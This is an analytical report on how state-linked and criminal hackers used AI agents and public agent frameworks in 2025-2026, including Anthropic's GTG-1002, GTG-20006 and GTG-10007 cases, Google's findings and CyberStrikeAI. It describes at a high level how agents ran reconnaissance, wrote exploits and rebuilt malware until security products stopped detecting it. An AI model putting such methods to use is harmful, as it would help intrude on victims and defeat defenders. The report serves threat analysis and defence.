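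MITRE ATT&CK has added the campaign to its catalogue, but its only source for every technique it lists is Anthropic's account, so the entry is not independent corroboration. It appears that no victim has come forward and no security firm has published an investigation of a victim's network. Anthropic has noted only one factual correction on its public summary, to the speed of the requests. It has kept its other claims, including that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

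Later cases make it less likely that GTG-1002 was an invention or a fluke. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations described, and the hackers divided the work between people and agents much as GTG-1002 had a year earlier. But Anthropic also reported GTG-1002 and chose which later cases to publish, and some of those cases may have involved more capable models. They also cannot confirm who was behind GTG-1002 or how much of the work Claude did.

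## November 2025 to November 2026: state groups and attack frameworks in Google's reports

Google can see parts of an operation that were hidden from Anthropic in the GTG-1002 case. It runs Gemini, so it has the requests that hackers type into that model. It also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins, so its analysts can examine hacked machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, draws on both sources in regular reports. Over the five reports it published between November 2025 and November 2026, some state groups went from asking a model questions to running ready-made attack software, and Google became much more alarmed.

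### Gemini accounts and victims' networks

In late 2025 Google's analysts got better at matching Gemini requests to attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6418, a hacking group, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google has not tied UNC6418 to a country. Temp.HEX, a China-based group, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about people in Pakistan and soon included similar targets there in a campaign. This match is looser because Google did not see Temp.HEX attack the same people it had researched.

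The Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt MuddyWater's campaign.

When hackers use another company's model or run one themselves, Google sees much less and has to work out the model's role from what they leave behind. In May 2026 it reported that criminals had written an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular administration tool. Google did not think they had used Gemini, but it had high confidence that some model had helped. The code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a made-up severity score. Such clues can show that a model wrote a program, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent later ran it.

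### Chinese groups try HexStrike

In the last quarter of 2025, within a few months of the GTG-1002 campaign, the Chinese group APT31, which American prosecutors have linked to the Ministry of State Security, was trying out HexStrike AI with Gemini. HexStrike AI is a free program that connects a model to hacking tools through MCP. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the hackers posed as security researchers and had Gemini analyse ways into specific American targets and draw up plans for testing them. The material they gave Gemini included results from tests for database flaws.

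Google treated this as reconnaissance, reported no break-in and disabled the accounts. It did not make clear whether Gemini ran HexStrike's tools itself or only interpreted results the hackers supplied. If Gemini only interpreted results, APT31 was still using it as an adviser.

A second Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. It also tried to build its own AI tool to audit code for flaws. Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules, and Google disabled the group's accounts too.

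By May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had stronger evidence that hackers were using agents. It had analysed a suspected Chinese group that used HexStrike against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group paired HexStrike with Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts, the links between them and when each was true. With it, the agent could keep an up-to-date record of a target and choose its next tool based on what it had already found. Google named two of the tools: subfinder, which lists a company's web addresses, and httpx, which checks which of them respond. At the same time the group used Strix, a framework in which several agents look for vulnerabilities and test whether they are real.

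Google did not name the model or report the result of the attack. Both tools it named are for reconnaissance, and its conclusion was about finding weaknesses at scale with little human oversight. The case is good evidence that a probable state group had delegated reconnaissance to agents, but it does not show that the agents stole anything.

North Korea's APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether sample exploits worked. Google thought the resulting stock of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. The group did not need an agent inside a victim's network for this work, and it could use the exploits later by hand.

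Google also found hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported flaws between 2010 and 2016. Google listed the add-on among the methods of Chinese and North Korean groups but did not say who used it. A model given these cases may find flaws that it would otherwise miss. The add-on is part of the wrapper and supplies specialist knowledge that a developer might otherwise try to add by fine-tuning.

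In September 2026 Google reported that one Chinese group was experimenting with AI development tools to build an automated pipeline for breaking in and for the work that follows. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes several other state groups from the same report that still used models mostly as assistants. A Chinese group that Google calls Basin Castle asked models for profiles of valuable targets and for help with commands that had failed inside a network. Iran's APT42 used them to look up email addresses and translate its phishing material, as it had in 2024.

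### What a public framework contains

GTG-1002's operators put most of their effort into connecting existing tools to Claude and keeping long operations on track. A group that starts with a public framework can skip much of that work. The table matches the main parts of GTG-1002's system with their rough public counterparts.

| What GTG-1002 needed | Where a group can now get it |
|---|---|
| Connectors between the model and hacking tools | HexStrike AI |
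| Records that last from one session to the next | Graphiti, or a framework's own memory |
| Software that divides the work among several agents | Strix, PentAGI or Cairn |
| Tests of whether a suspected flaw is real | Strix |
| Access to a capable model | A subscription, a stolen account or an open-weight model |
| A network that hides the hackers' traffic | The hackers must arrange it |
| Targets, and a judgement of what the stolen data is worth | The hackers must decide |

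PentAGI and Cairn, like Strix, are open-source systems for penetration testing. An operator gives Cairn a starting point and an objective in plain language. Cairn coordinates several agents that plan the work, carry it out and change their approach as results come in.

A public framework saves the most work for small groups. A large intelligence service can pay programmers to write a wrapper, and it may prefer one that nobody else has studied. A public framework also has to suit many users, whereas GTG-1002 could design its system around its own approvals and records. But even a well-staffed service can use a public framework to test the idea in an afternoon before assigning anyone to build its own version, and APT31 may have been doing this.

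Criminals have built businesses on the same parts. Google found that Xanthorox, a hacking service sold on underground forums, relied on commercial models and open-source MCP servers, although its sellers claimed it had its own model.

### Cairn, PentAGI and ARTEX in real attacks

In the autumn of 2026, several companies reported within a few weeks of each other that attackers had used public frameworks in real intrusions. On 12 November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attacks with Cairn. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. That is about half, while GTG-1002's rate was roughly one in seven, but the two are hard to compare because the targets differed and "access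 or data" may include smaller successes than Anthropic's confirmed break-ins.

Amazon had found another group's copy of Cairn on 10 September, on a server the hackers had left open to the internet. The server held the operator's prompts and a history of the agents' actions. The operator wrote in simplified Chinese, kept the clock on Chinese time and attacked universities in East Asia, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. These clues point to China but don't show who the operator worked for.

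Much of the history records failed attempts. In one, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours and did not get in. Among other things, they tried Log4Shell, a well-known flaw that software makers had fixed almost five years earlier. In another attempt, they spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 combinations of login details. After about a day without success, they exploited an apparent zero-day in an AI application for medical imaging (Zorz, 2026, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*).

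In the failed 16-hour attempt, the framework's main advantage was probably persistence rather than speed. It averaged about nine actions an hour. A person might well have matched that pace for an hour or two, but few would have kept it up through the night on an unpromising target.

In its November report, Google also described intrusion activity with the Cairn framework against organisations that included some in the American aerospace sector, and a tool based on PentAGI that scanned organisations across Asia for weaknesses, according to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Aerospace companies are a traditional target for state spies, but anyone can download Cairn, so finding it in a network is almost no evidence of who put it there. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reports that Chinese and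 North Korean hackers were using AI platforms to analyse stolen information and spread through networks.

Another such framework, ARTEX, proved hard to take out of circulation. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October. On 30 October, after recent intrusions involving agent frameworks, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on dealing with them. A few days later, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the security firms CrowdStrike and Kaspersky had described Chinese-linked hackers using ARTEX and a similar platform, CyberStrikeAI. In late November the FBI warned that modified copies of ARTEX and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

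One of those copies contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever added it. Hackers who download a framework from a stranger may therefore expose their own operation. A careful intelligence service would have to inspect the code first, which would use up some of the time the framework saves.

### How Google's verdict changed

Google Threat Intelligence Group announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse" in November 2025, mainly because of malware such as LAMEHUG, which queried a model while running. Google considered state groups' use of Gemini less significant. One suspected Chinese group had asked Gemini for help at several stages of an intrusion, including with cloud systems it did not know well, but Google attributed this to productivity rather than new capabilities.

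Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen any state group achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It had found an advertised tool for creating autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone was using such capabilities in attacks. Anthropic had already published its account of GTG-1002, so Google was presumably reporting only what its own analysts had observed.

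In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of "industrial-scale application" of AI by hackers and described AI models as active participants in attacks, no longer just advisers. By September its chief analyst, John Hultquist, was telling reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). His claim is about how many hackers use AI, and it includes uses as minor as asking a chatbot to translate an email.

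Google made its strongest claims on 16 November 2026, in a Google Threat Intelligence Group report subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" and an accompanying statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The main new evidence was a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server together with data stolen from victims.

When a software maker releases an update, a skilled hacker can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw it fixes. Anyone who has not installed the update is still vulnerable. The new system automatically examined updates, identified the flaws, wrote exploits and tried them on computers that still ran the old version. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes the system to Russian-speaking hackers. According to Matthews, its operator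 was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and Google did not disclose how many attacks had succeeded.

Neither the language nor the targets show that the operator worked for the Russian state. A criminal group, which SecurityWeek identifies as TeamPCP, carried out the most automated attack in Google's September report. It used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the attacker had first broken into an organisation's cloud systems. Criminal activity therefore explains much of Google's change of mind, and its public evidence about state groups is more limited than the slogan suggests.

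An attack described as "autonomous" can still involve people. According to Mancini (2026), in the Hill article *Google*, Google's analysts said that the threat had reached "Stage 5", at which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. GTG-1002 would have met that definition in September 2025, more than a year before Google announced that the threat had reached this stage, although agents became much more common in the meantime.

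Google also had a commercial interest in the threat. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day, advertises a security product that uses Gemini against automated attacks. Hultquist argued that defenders would have to adopt agents too or risk falling behind. He may be right, and the reports from Amazon and Unit 42, which also sell security services, support the claim that agents now take part in real intrusions.

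### Old flaws at greater speed

Hultquist said that attackers mostly still went after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". This fits the individual cases. APT45 worked through published vulnerabilities, and exploit_agent needed an update to direct its search. The Cairn agents at the universities tried an old flaw and a long list of passwords before they found anything new.

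An organisation that installs updates promptly and requires more than a password to log in is therefore still protected against much of this activity. A company that tests each update for two weeks before installing it could once hope that few hackers would write an exploit in that time. That delay is more dangerous when software starts working on an exploit as soon as each update appears.

Attackers have rarely used previously unknown flaws so far. The two-factor exploit that Google found in May let criminals skip the second login step, but they still needed a valid password. It relied on a faulty assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that Google says conventional scanners tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. If agents find many more such errors, installing updates promptly will help less, because the software's maker will not know what to fix.

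Some of the exploits that models write in these frameworks still do not work, and the agents often leave recognisable traces. Otto reports Google's view that the tools give up stealth for speed. This is a bigger problem for spies than for thieves, because tens of thousands of failed logins can alert a victim before a spy has read any documents. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect and to need fewer people.

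## 2026: a Russian espionage group's self-repairing toolkit

The attack frameworks in Google's reports often left traces that defenders could recognise. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security software could detect its malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until it went undetected.

The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used Claude at every stage of its operations, from researching targets to sorting stolen data. It spied mainly on Ukraine and on companies that supply military drones.

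### The link to Russian intelligence

Anthropic words the attribution cautiously. It says its view is "consistent with public reporting" that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, the suspected hacking team of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It gives no level of confidence, whereas it had high confidence that China sponsored GTG-1002. But elsewhere in its report, it plainly calls GTG-20006 a state espionage operator.

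Anthropic's own evidence is that one operator, who used the handle "JackPoterz", spoke Russian, and that the group's methods and targets resembled those of Russian state spies. The operator's language is weak evidence of a link to the Russian state, but few criminals would target Ukrainian ministries, embassies and drone suppliers all at once.

On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) published an account of CaptiveCrunch, a campaign in which hackers took control of guest Wi-Fi in hotels. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used the same method. Microsoft attributes CaptiveCrunch to Storm-2945, its name for a team within Midnight Blizzard. It based this on similarities to another Midnight Blizzard team, including the type of phishing, the way the hackers copied email, their use of messaging apps to approach victims and their choice of victims.

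Eight days earlier, in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026) at the security company ReliaQuest had compared the hotel attacks to the work of APT28, the Russian military intelligence group behind LAMEHUG. APT28 had redirected traffic from home and office routers in a similar way. The researchers did not attribute the hotel attacks to APT28 because they had found similar methods but no shared servers or code. Microsoft noticed the same resemblance but still attributed the attacks to Midnight Blizzard. The evidence for a Russian state group is therefore stronger than the evidence for the SVR in particular.

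Microsoft's and Anthropic's judgements are also not fully independent of each other. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so some of the reporting that Anthropic calls consistent with its own view may rest on its own information. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

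### Targets and thefts

Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The figure counts targets, not break-ins, although Otto (2026) wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" them all. The number of targets was probably well above 20, because Anthropic also says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

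The table lists the main thefts that Anthropic reports.

| Victims | What the hackers took |
|---|---|
| At least two makers of drone components | The contents of their mailboxes |
| The owner of a drone vision system | The complete software development kit |
| At least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute | Email |
| A government technology authority in North Africa | More than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies |
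| WhatsApp users | Conversations in Russian and Ukrainian |

The hackers spent several days taking apart the software development kit, which contains the programs and documentation that engineers need to build on a product. They worked out the vision system's design, hardware parts and suppliers, and found details of an unannounced product. Russia could use such information to copy the system, look for weaknesses in it or pick the next supplier to hack. Anthropic does not name the owner or say how much of the analysis Claude did. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the hackers used Claude for it, which is likely, since Anthropic could hardly have followed the work otherwise.

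The hackers reached some people through hotel Wi-Fi. They broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi and changed the settings that direct guests' devices to websites, to send traffic to their own servers. Some guests then saw a fake update or repair message that led to malware. The hackers combined hotel guest records with data from the devices to find people connected to Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers.

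This method exposed many people of no obvious interest to Russian intelligence. Capraro and colleagues found hijacked Wi-Fi equipment in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The affected travellers worked in fields such as law, health care and retail. The hackers could collect information widely and decide later whom to pursue.

The group linked its own browsers to victims' WhatsApp accounts as extra devices and turned off read receipts so the owners would not notice. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The group also found flaws in camera streaming services that let it watch users' live video.

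The North African theft does not fit the focus on Ukraine, and Anthropic does not explain it. The hackers got in with stolen credentials for a remote-access system, then took over the server that managed the organisation's accounts.

### How the toolkit repaired itself

When a security company finds new malware, it usually writes a signature, which is a rule that recognises the file, and sends it to its customers. The hackers then have to change their program before they can rely on it again. Defenders cannot stop a spy agency this way, but they can force it to spend money on programmers and sometimes interrupt its operations.

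GTG-20006 automated its side of this contest as a loop:

1. AI agents monitored whether known security products detected the malware that the group was using.
2. When a product detected something, agents identified the parts responsible, changed them and rebuilt the program.
3. They checked the new version and repeated the changes until no product detected it.
4. The finished version went onto disposable servers, ready for victims' devices to download in the next phishing or hotel attack.

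Criminals have long paid for services that test malware against many antivirus products, and used programs that automatically scramble a file to disguise it. Microsoft found switches for such scrambling in the group's control panel. These programs apply the same kind of disguise to any file, whereas an agent can read the malware's code, work out what led to its detection and rewrite that part, which used to require a programmer.

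A made-up example shows how the loop shifts work to the defender. Suppose each version of the malware escapes detection for ten days. If a programmer needs another ten days to replace it, the hackers have working malware half the time, and the security company faces a new version every 20 days. If agents need only an hour, the hackers have working malware more than 99% of the time, and the company faces a new version about every ten days. The company's work has doubled, and the hackers' programmer is free to do something else.

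The advantage shrinks if defenders also get faster. If they detect each version within an hour, hackers who need an hour to rebuild it are back to having working malware half the time. Anthropic wrote that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. The qualification is needed because Anthropic has not published how long a round of the loop took, how many rounds the agents completed or how often a rebuilt program infected anyone's computer.

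The agents could also react only to detections they knew about. Testing the malware against a commercial product would not reveal that an analyst at a Ukrainian ministry had noticed it and was quietly watching.

Anthropic's argument also applies only to "static detections", which examine what a program contains. As with LAMEHUG, security software can instead watch for behaviour, such as accessing a browser's stored passwords. Most of the detections that Microsoft lists for CaptiveCrunch work this way. They are harder, but not impossible, to evade, and Microsoft found that one of the group's programs had been written to avoid a behavioural rule.

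Both companies say some of the group's malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving new antivirus signatures. This made the loop more useful, because a computer infected with an old version might never detect it, and the hackers would need the rebuilt version mainly for new victims.

### The other workflows and the people behind them

The group had automated much of its phishing as well. One workflow researched and registered web domains and set up their servers. Others sent the emails and checked for victims whose computers had connected. Claude also used public sources to research targets and built the lists of people to approach.

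Many of the attacks on email accounts abused a legitimate login method for devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions and printers. The device displays a code, which its owner types into a Microsoft page on another device. The hackers started such a login and persuaded the victim to enter the code, which gave them access to the victim's account without a password. The workflows then registered the hackers' devices with the victim's organisation so that the hackers could get back in later.

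The hackers intervened in the phishing mainly to edit "skills", files of instructions that Claude Code loads for a particular kind of task. A programmer might write one to explain how their company tests its software. If a phishing workflow worked poorly, a hacker could revise the relevant skill, and every later run would follow the new instructions. GTG-2002, the extortionist, had put all his standing instructions in one general file, whereas GTG-20006 had separate instructions for each kind of task.

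People were more closely involved once the group entered a network. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved to other machines under the hackers' direction. It also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic places the group in the middle of its range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision.

Some jobs renewed stolen login tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage on a schedule, with no human involvement. They may have needed the least intelligence of any part of the operation, even though they seem the most autonomous, because ordinary software can renew a token at set times. Anthropic does not say whether a model took part in each run or had only helped to write the script. If the jobs only ran a script, they could have continued after the group lost access to Claude.

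Anthropic says the group used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company says it found no malicious hacking with its stronger models, Fable and Mythos.

### Custom malware instead of free tools

GTG-1002 wrote very little malware and had Claude run mostly free testing tools. GTG-20006 had two families of Windows implants, malware for iPhones and Android phones, a password stealer, a phishing platform and a console for managing hacked accounts. Custom malware is useful to spies who want to stay on a computer for months, but someone has to maintain it, so a group with a large collection gains more from automatic repairs than one that relies on free tools.

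The group built parts of the toolkit from existing software. Anthropic describes the Android malware as a rebranded version of an existing program, and the WhatsApp platform relied partly on an open-source library. Microsoft found that the group had also based part of its password theft on an existing tool.

The two groups also automated different things. GTG-1002's software carried an attack from one phase to the next, stopping for approval at certain points. GTG-20006 appears to have used separate workflows for preparation and upkeep, with people directing the intrusions. Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work for GTG-1002, but it has not estimated Claude's share for GTG-20006.

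It is also unclear how much the group gained from AI. Midnight Blizzard had used the login-code trick since August 2024, and Microsoft does not consider the newer version fundamentally novel. The SVR can presumably afford programmers to write malware and staff to send phishing emails. Anthropic says a campaign like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible given the range of tools and victims, but Anthropic does not compare the group's output with its earlier work. AI probably helped the group work faster and at greater volume.

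### What other companies found

Outsiders have much better evidence for the hotel attacks than for GTG-1002. Capraro and colleagues examined the hijacked Wi-Fi equipment and listed four web domains and three internet addresses that the hackers used, all of which also appear in Microsoft's list. Microsoft had not established how the hackers got in, but it suspected that they had reached something the venues shared, because the affected networks had similar equipment and management systems. Anthropic later found that the group had broken into three Wi-Fi vendors with stolen administrator credentials, which would explain the pattern.

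Anthropic's and Microsoft's accounts of the malware also overlap. Anthropic lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc, while Microsoft describes an implant that was disguised as a "Cloud Sync Service" and reported to a panel labelled "CloudSync Console". Neither company says these are the same program, though it seems likely.

Less outside evidence exists for the group's use of AI. Microsoft says that AI supported "a significant portion" of Storm-2945's operations, but it names no model and does not explain how it knows. OpenAI's help with the investigation could mean that the group had used its models too, or only that OpenAI shared information. Capraro and colleagues do not mention the hackers using AI, but they were studying redirected traffic, which looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote the software behind it.

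Two of Microsoft's findings fit the repair loop. Microsoft saw the hackers rapidly revising their main implant, and their panel could send new versions to computers they had already infected. It also found a password-stealing program full of comments that named particular Microsoft detections and explained how the code avoided them. Microsoft thought the author might have used AI. A model told to get past a certain detection could well leave such notes, but so could a careful programmer. No outside company has reported seeing agents detect, rebuild and redeploy the malware on their own, so that claim still depends on Anthropic.

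Neither Microsoft nor ReliaQuest mentions the most serious thefts, those of the drone development kit and the North African identity records. Anthropic has not named any of the victims.

Other defenders can look for the group using the indicators of compromise that Anthropic published with its report. Microsoft released 12 of its own: four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints. The loop would soon make the fingerprints useless, because even a small change to a program changes its fingerprint. Microsoft therefore also published searches for features that might survive a rebuild, such as the implant's folder and service name.

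Martin noted that security experts had largely applauded Anthropic's report, although it gives no overall figures for misuse. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies would stop publishing such cases unless someone encouraged or required them to continue.

Anthropic has not said how long the group used Claude before the company noticed. Microsoft dates Storm-2945's AI-assisted operations from February 2026 and first saw one of the group's domains on 23 July, so the hackers were active for at least five months. Anthropic was helping Microsoft investigate by the end of July. It says it disrupted the group's activity but gives no date.

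## Campaigns whose state sponsorship is uncertain

Russian intelligence was the obvious suspect behind GTG-20006 because of the group's interest in Ukrainian ministries and drone makers. Some other campaigns have no obvious suspect, and in one case a government has named a culprit without publishing evidence that outsiders can check. Such cases are harder to judge now that a few people with AI agents can do work that used to require a large staff.

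### The students in Changsha

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a "sustained espionage operation" by a group of Chinese-speaking hackers it calls GTG-10007, who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two members were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic describes a team of more than two without giving its size, though Otto at one point credits the group's research to two undergraduates alone.

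The hackers targeted about fifty organisations, including energy, health and finance companies and government agencies in several countries. They took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. They entered a retailer's live systems and showed they could change them. They also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic does not say whether these were the only successes.

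The group's wrapper resembled GTG-1002's. A lead agent split jobs among many subagents, an arrangement Anthropic calls an "agent swarm". Between sessions, the wrapper saved target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each attack. Separate workflows handled break-ins, malware development and the scanning of foreign government networks. Some of the group's research and collection continued while the operators were away.

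One set of agents looked for unknown flaws in network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's computers. An agent translated an appliance's software into a more readable form, compared it with a library of earlier findings and suggested where a flaw might be. It then wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy of the appliance in the group's laboratory, revising the exploit until it worked.

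One of these workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. Models also produce false positives, and Anthropic does not say how many of these flaws were real. Separately, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and built working exploits for several families of appliances. It also tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at government organisations around the world, but Anthropic does not say whether any attempt succeeded.

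Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule and downloaded public documents such as military doctrine, regional defence news and American government contract notices. Other software summarised and scored the documents in the style of an intelligence report, then sent digests to a web portal. This activity is some of the best evidence about whom the group may have worked for.

### Spies, contractors or students

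The group produced regular digests of foreign military news, which few students would need. Its portal suggests that it expected other people to read them, and Anthropic says the subjects matched the priorities of state intelligence. The group also scanned foreign government and diplomatic networks, which fits a state customer.

Anthropic's numbering may be another hint of state sponsorship. GTG-10007 is in the same series as GTG-10002, which appears to be the new number for GTG-1002, whereas the criminals and the political activist in the September report have numbers above 50000. But Anthropic does not explain the scheme, and the first digit might stand for China rather than the Chinese government.

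The strongest evidence against state direction is that the hackers personally carried out intrusions only against victims inside China, although their automated workflows searched for targets worldwide. China's foreign intelligence services would have little use for those victims, and hackers who steal from Chinese companies risk trouble with the Chinese police. The hackers may have been practising, or stealing data to sell. But China's domestic security agencies have reasons to watch people and companies at home, so the choice of victims does not rule out a state customer.

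It is unclear how this pattern fits with the theft from the Southeast Asian agency. The agents may have retrieved those records without a person directing them, or Anthropic may use the term "hands-on" only for moving from machine to machine inside a network.

The hackers could also have been contractors, or people hoping to become contractors, who broke in first and planned to look for a government buyer later, as i-Soon did. A private stock of exploits and a ready-made intelligence service would be useful to a small firm looking for government work, or to someone applying for a job at a security company.

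This seems the most likely explanation because it accounts for both the foreign military reading and the Chinese victims, but it is still a guess. Anthropic names no agency, client or payment and never calls this group state-sponsored. Even "state-linked" goes slightly beyond the published evidence. Anthropic lists indicators of compromise for GTG-20006 but not for this group, so other companies have little to search for.

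### Why skill is no longer a reliable clue

Investigators used to take sophisticated work as a sign of state involvement because few other employers would pay for so much skilled labour. In Changsha, AI agents did much of that labour for a group that included two students.

Anthropic concluded that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that states carry out 100 of every 1,000 serious intrusions, and that 80% of the state intrusions look sophisticated, compared with 5% of the others. An analyst who always blamed a state for a sophisticated-looking intrusion would be right 64% of the time, because 80 of these intrusions would come from states and 45 from everyone else. If AI raised the 5% to 40% and state intrusions stayed the same, everyone else would produce 360 sophisticated-looking intrusions,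 and the analyst would be right only 18% of the time.

An analyst could misjudge another of Anthropic's cases. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacker exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, on at least four victims' sites. The hacker took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

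Anthropic attributes the campaign to a single political activist, whom it calls GTG-50029. An analyst who knew only the targets and methods might have suspected a foreign intelligence service preparing to interfere in an election. The choice of targets is often better evidence of state sponsorship than the attacker's skill, but in this case it could have reinforced that mistake. Anthropic does not say why it ruled out a state, and a spy can pose as an activist.

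Some kinds of sophistication may still help analysts identify state sponsorship. Anthropic's cases show AI supplying technical knowledge and labour, but not a lone hacker staying hidden in infrastructure networks for years, as Volt Typhoon reportedly did, or combining stolen email with reports from human spies. Analysts can also use evidence that does not depend on skill, such as the servers and working hours that Anthropic cited in the GTG-1002 case.

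Crude work does not rule out a state either, as the suspected Russian origin of the very simple LAMEHUG malware suggests.

### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

CyberStrikeAI is a free offensive agent framework that connects a model to more than 100 security tools. A programmer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ first posted it publicly on 8 November 2025, five days before Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, a Chinese campaign that used a similar kind of wrapper.

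In October 2026, TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, published an analysis of three server environments that hackers had used against organisations in Japan. The environments held the hackers' tools, target lists, results and command histories, but only one contained CyberStrikeAI. The table is based on The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

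| Operation | What AI did | What the hackers did or obtained |
|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | 44 agents divided the work, from reconnaissance to written reports | Tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| A 24-day campaign in August and September 2026 | Helped a person plan attacks and write tools | Stole land and business records, Windows credentials and email data through a mapping server with default login details |
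| At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 | Helped an experienced hacker write tools and scripts | Attacked VPN devices and other network equipment, mostly as opportunities arose |

The 44 agents could look for a flaw, exploit it, keep access, steal data, write up the results and produce fake login pages in Japanese. But TrendAI says the 19 organisations were "subjected to validation activity", meaning the agents checked whether suspected weaknesses were real, so not all 19 were necessarily broken into. The Hacker News does not report how many of them lost data, if any did, though it does describe a theft in the human-led 24-day campaign.

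For each organisation, the agents left a report in the same format, with an index of evidence. Legitimate penetration testers produce similar reports for clients. A criminal or spy could use the agents' reports as a list of places to attack next, and would not need to understand each network before choosing one.

Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), the Japanese version of the analysis, says the hackers still used known kinds of weakness, entering through outdated systems exposed to the internet and faulty settings. TrendAI compared the work to "looking for unlocked doors", which AI lets attackers do at thousands of places at once.

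Nobody has publicly established which models ran the 44 agents. Claude and DeepSeek are possibilities because of an earlier campaign. In February 2026, Amazon reported that an attacker had used both while breaking into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries (The Hacker News, 2026). Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, found CyberStrikeAI running on a server from that campaign (*Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*). But a different operator in October could have connected the framework to other models. Without knowing which models were used, outsiders cannot tell which provider, if any, had records of the attacks on Japan.

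### The developer's ties to the Chinese state

Team Cymru judges that Ed1s0nZ has "some ties to the Chinese government". In December 2025 the developer submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, which belongs to the research team of the Chinese security company Knownsec. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK*, an analysis of the company's leaked files, describes Knownsec as a contractor for China's military and its Ministry of State Security. But submitting a free tool to a well-known company's project does not show that the developer works for the company or its clients.

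A second, more direct tie comes from Ed1s0nZ's online profile, which in January 2026 listed an award for contributions in 2024 to China's national vulnerability database. The Ministry of State Security oversees the database. The developer later removed the mention of the award. Team Cymru suspects an attempt to hide the connection, but the developer may also have wanted less attention because the tool had just appeared in reports about crime.

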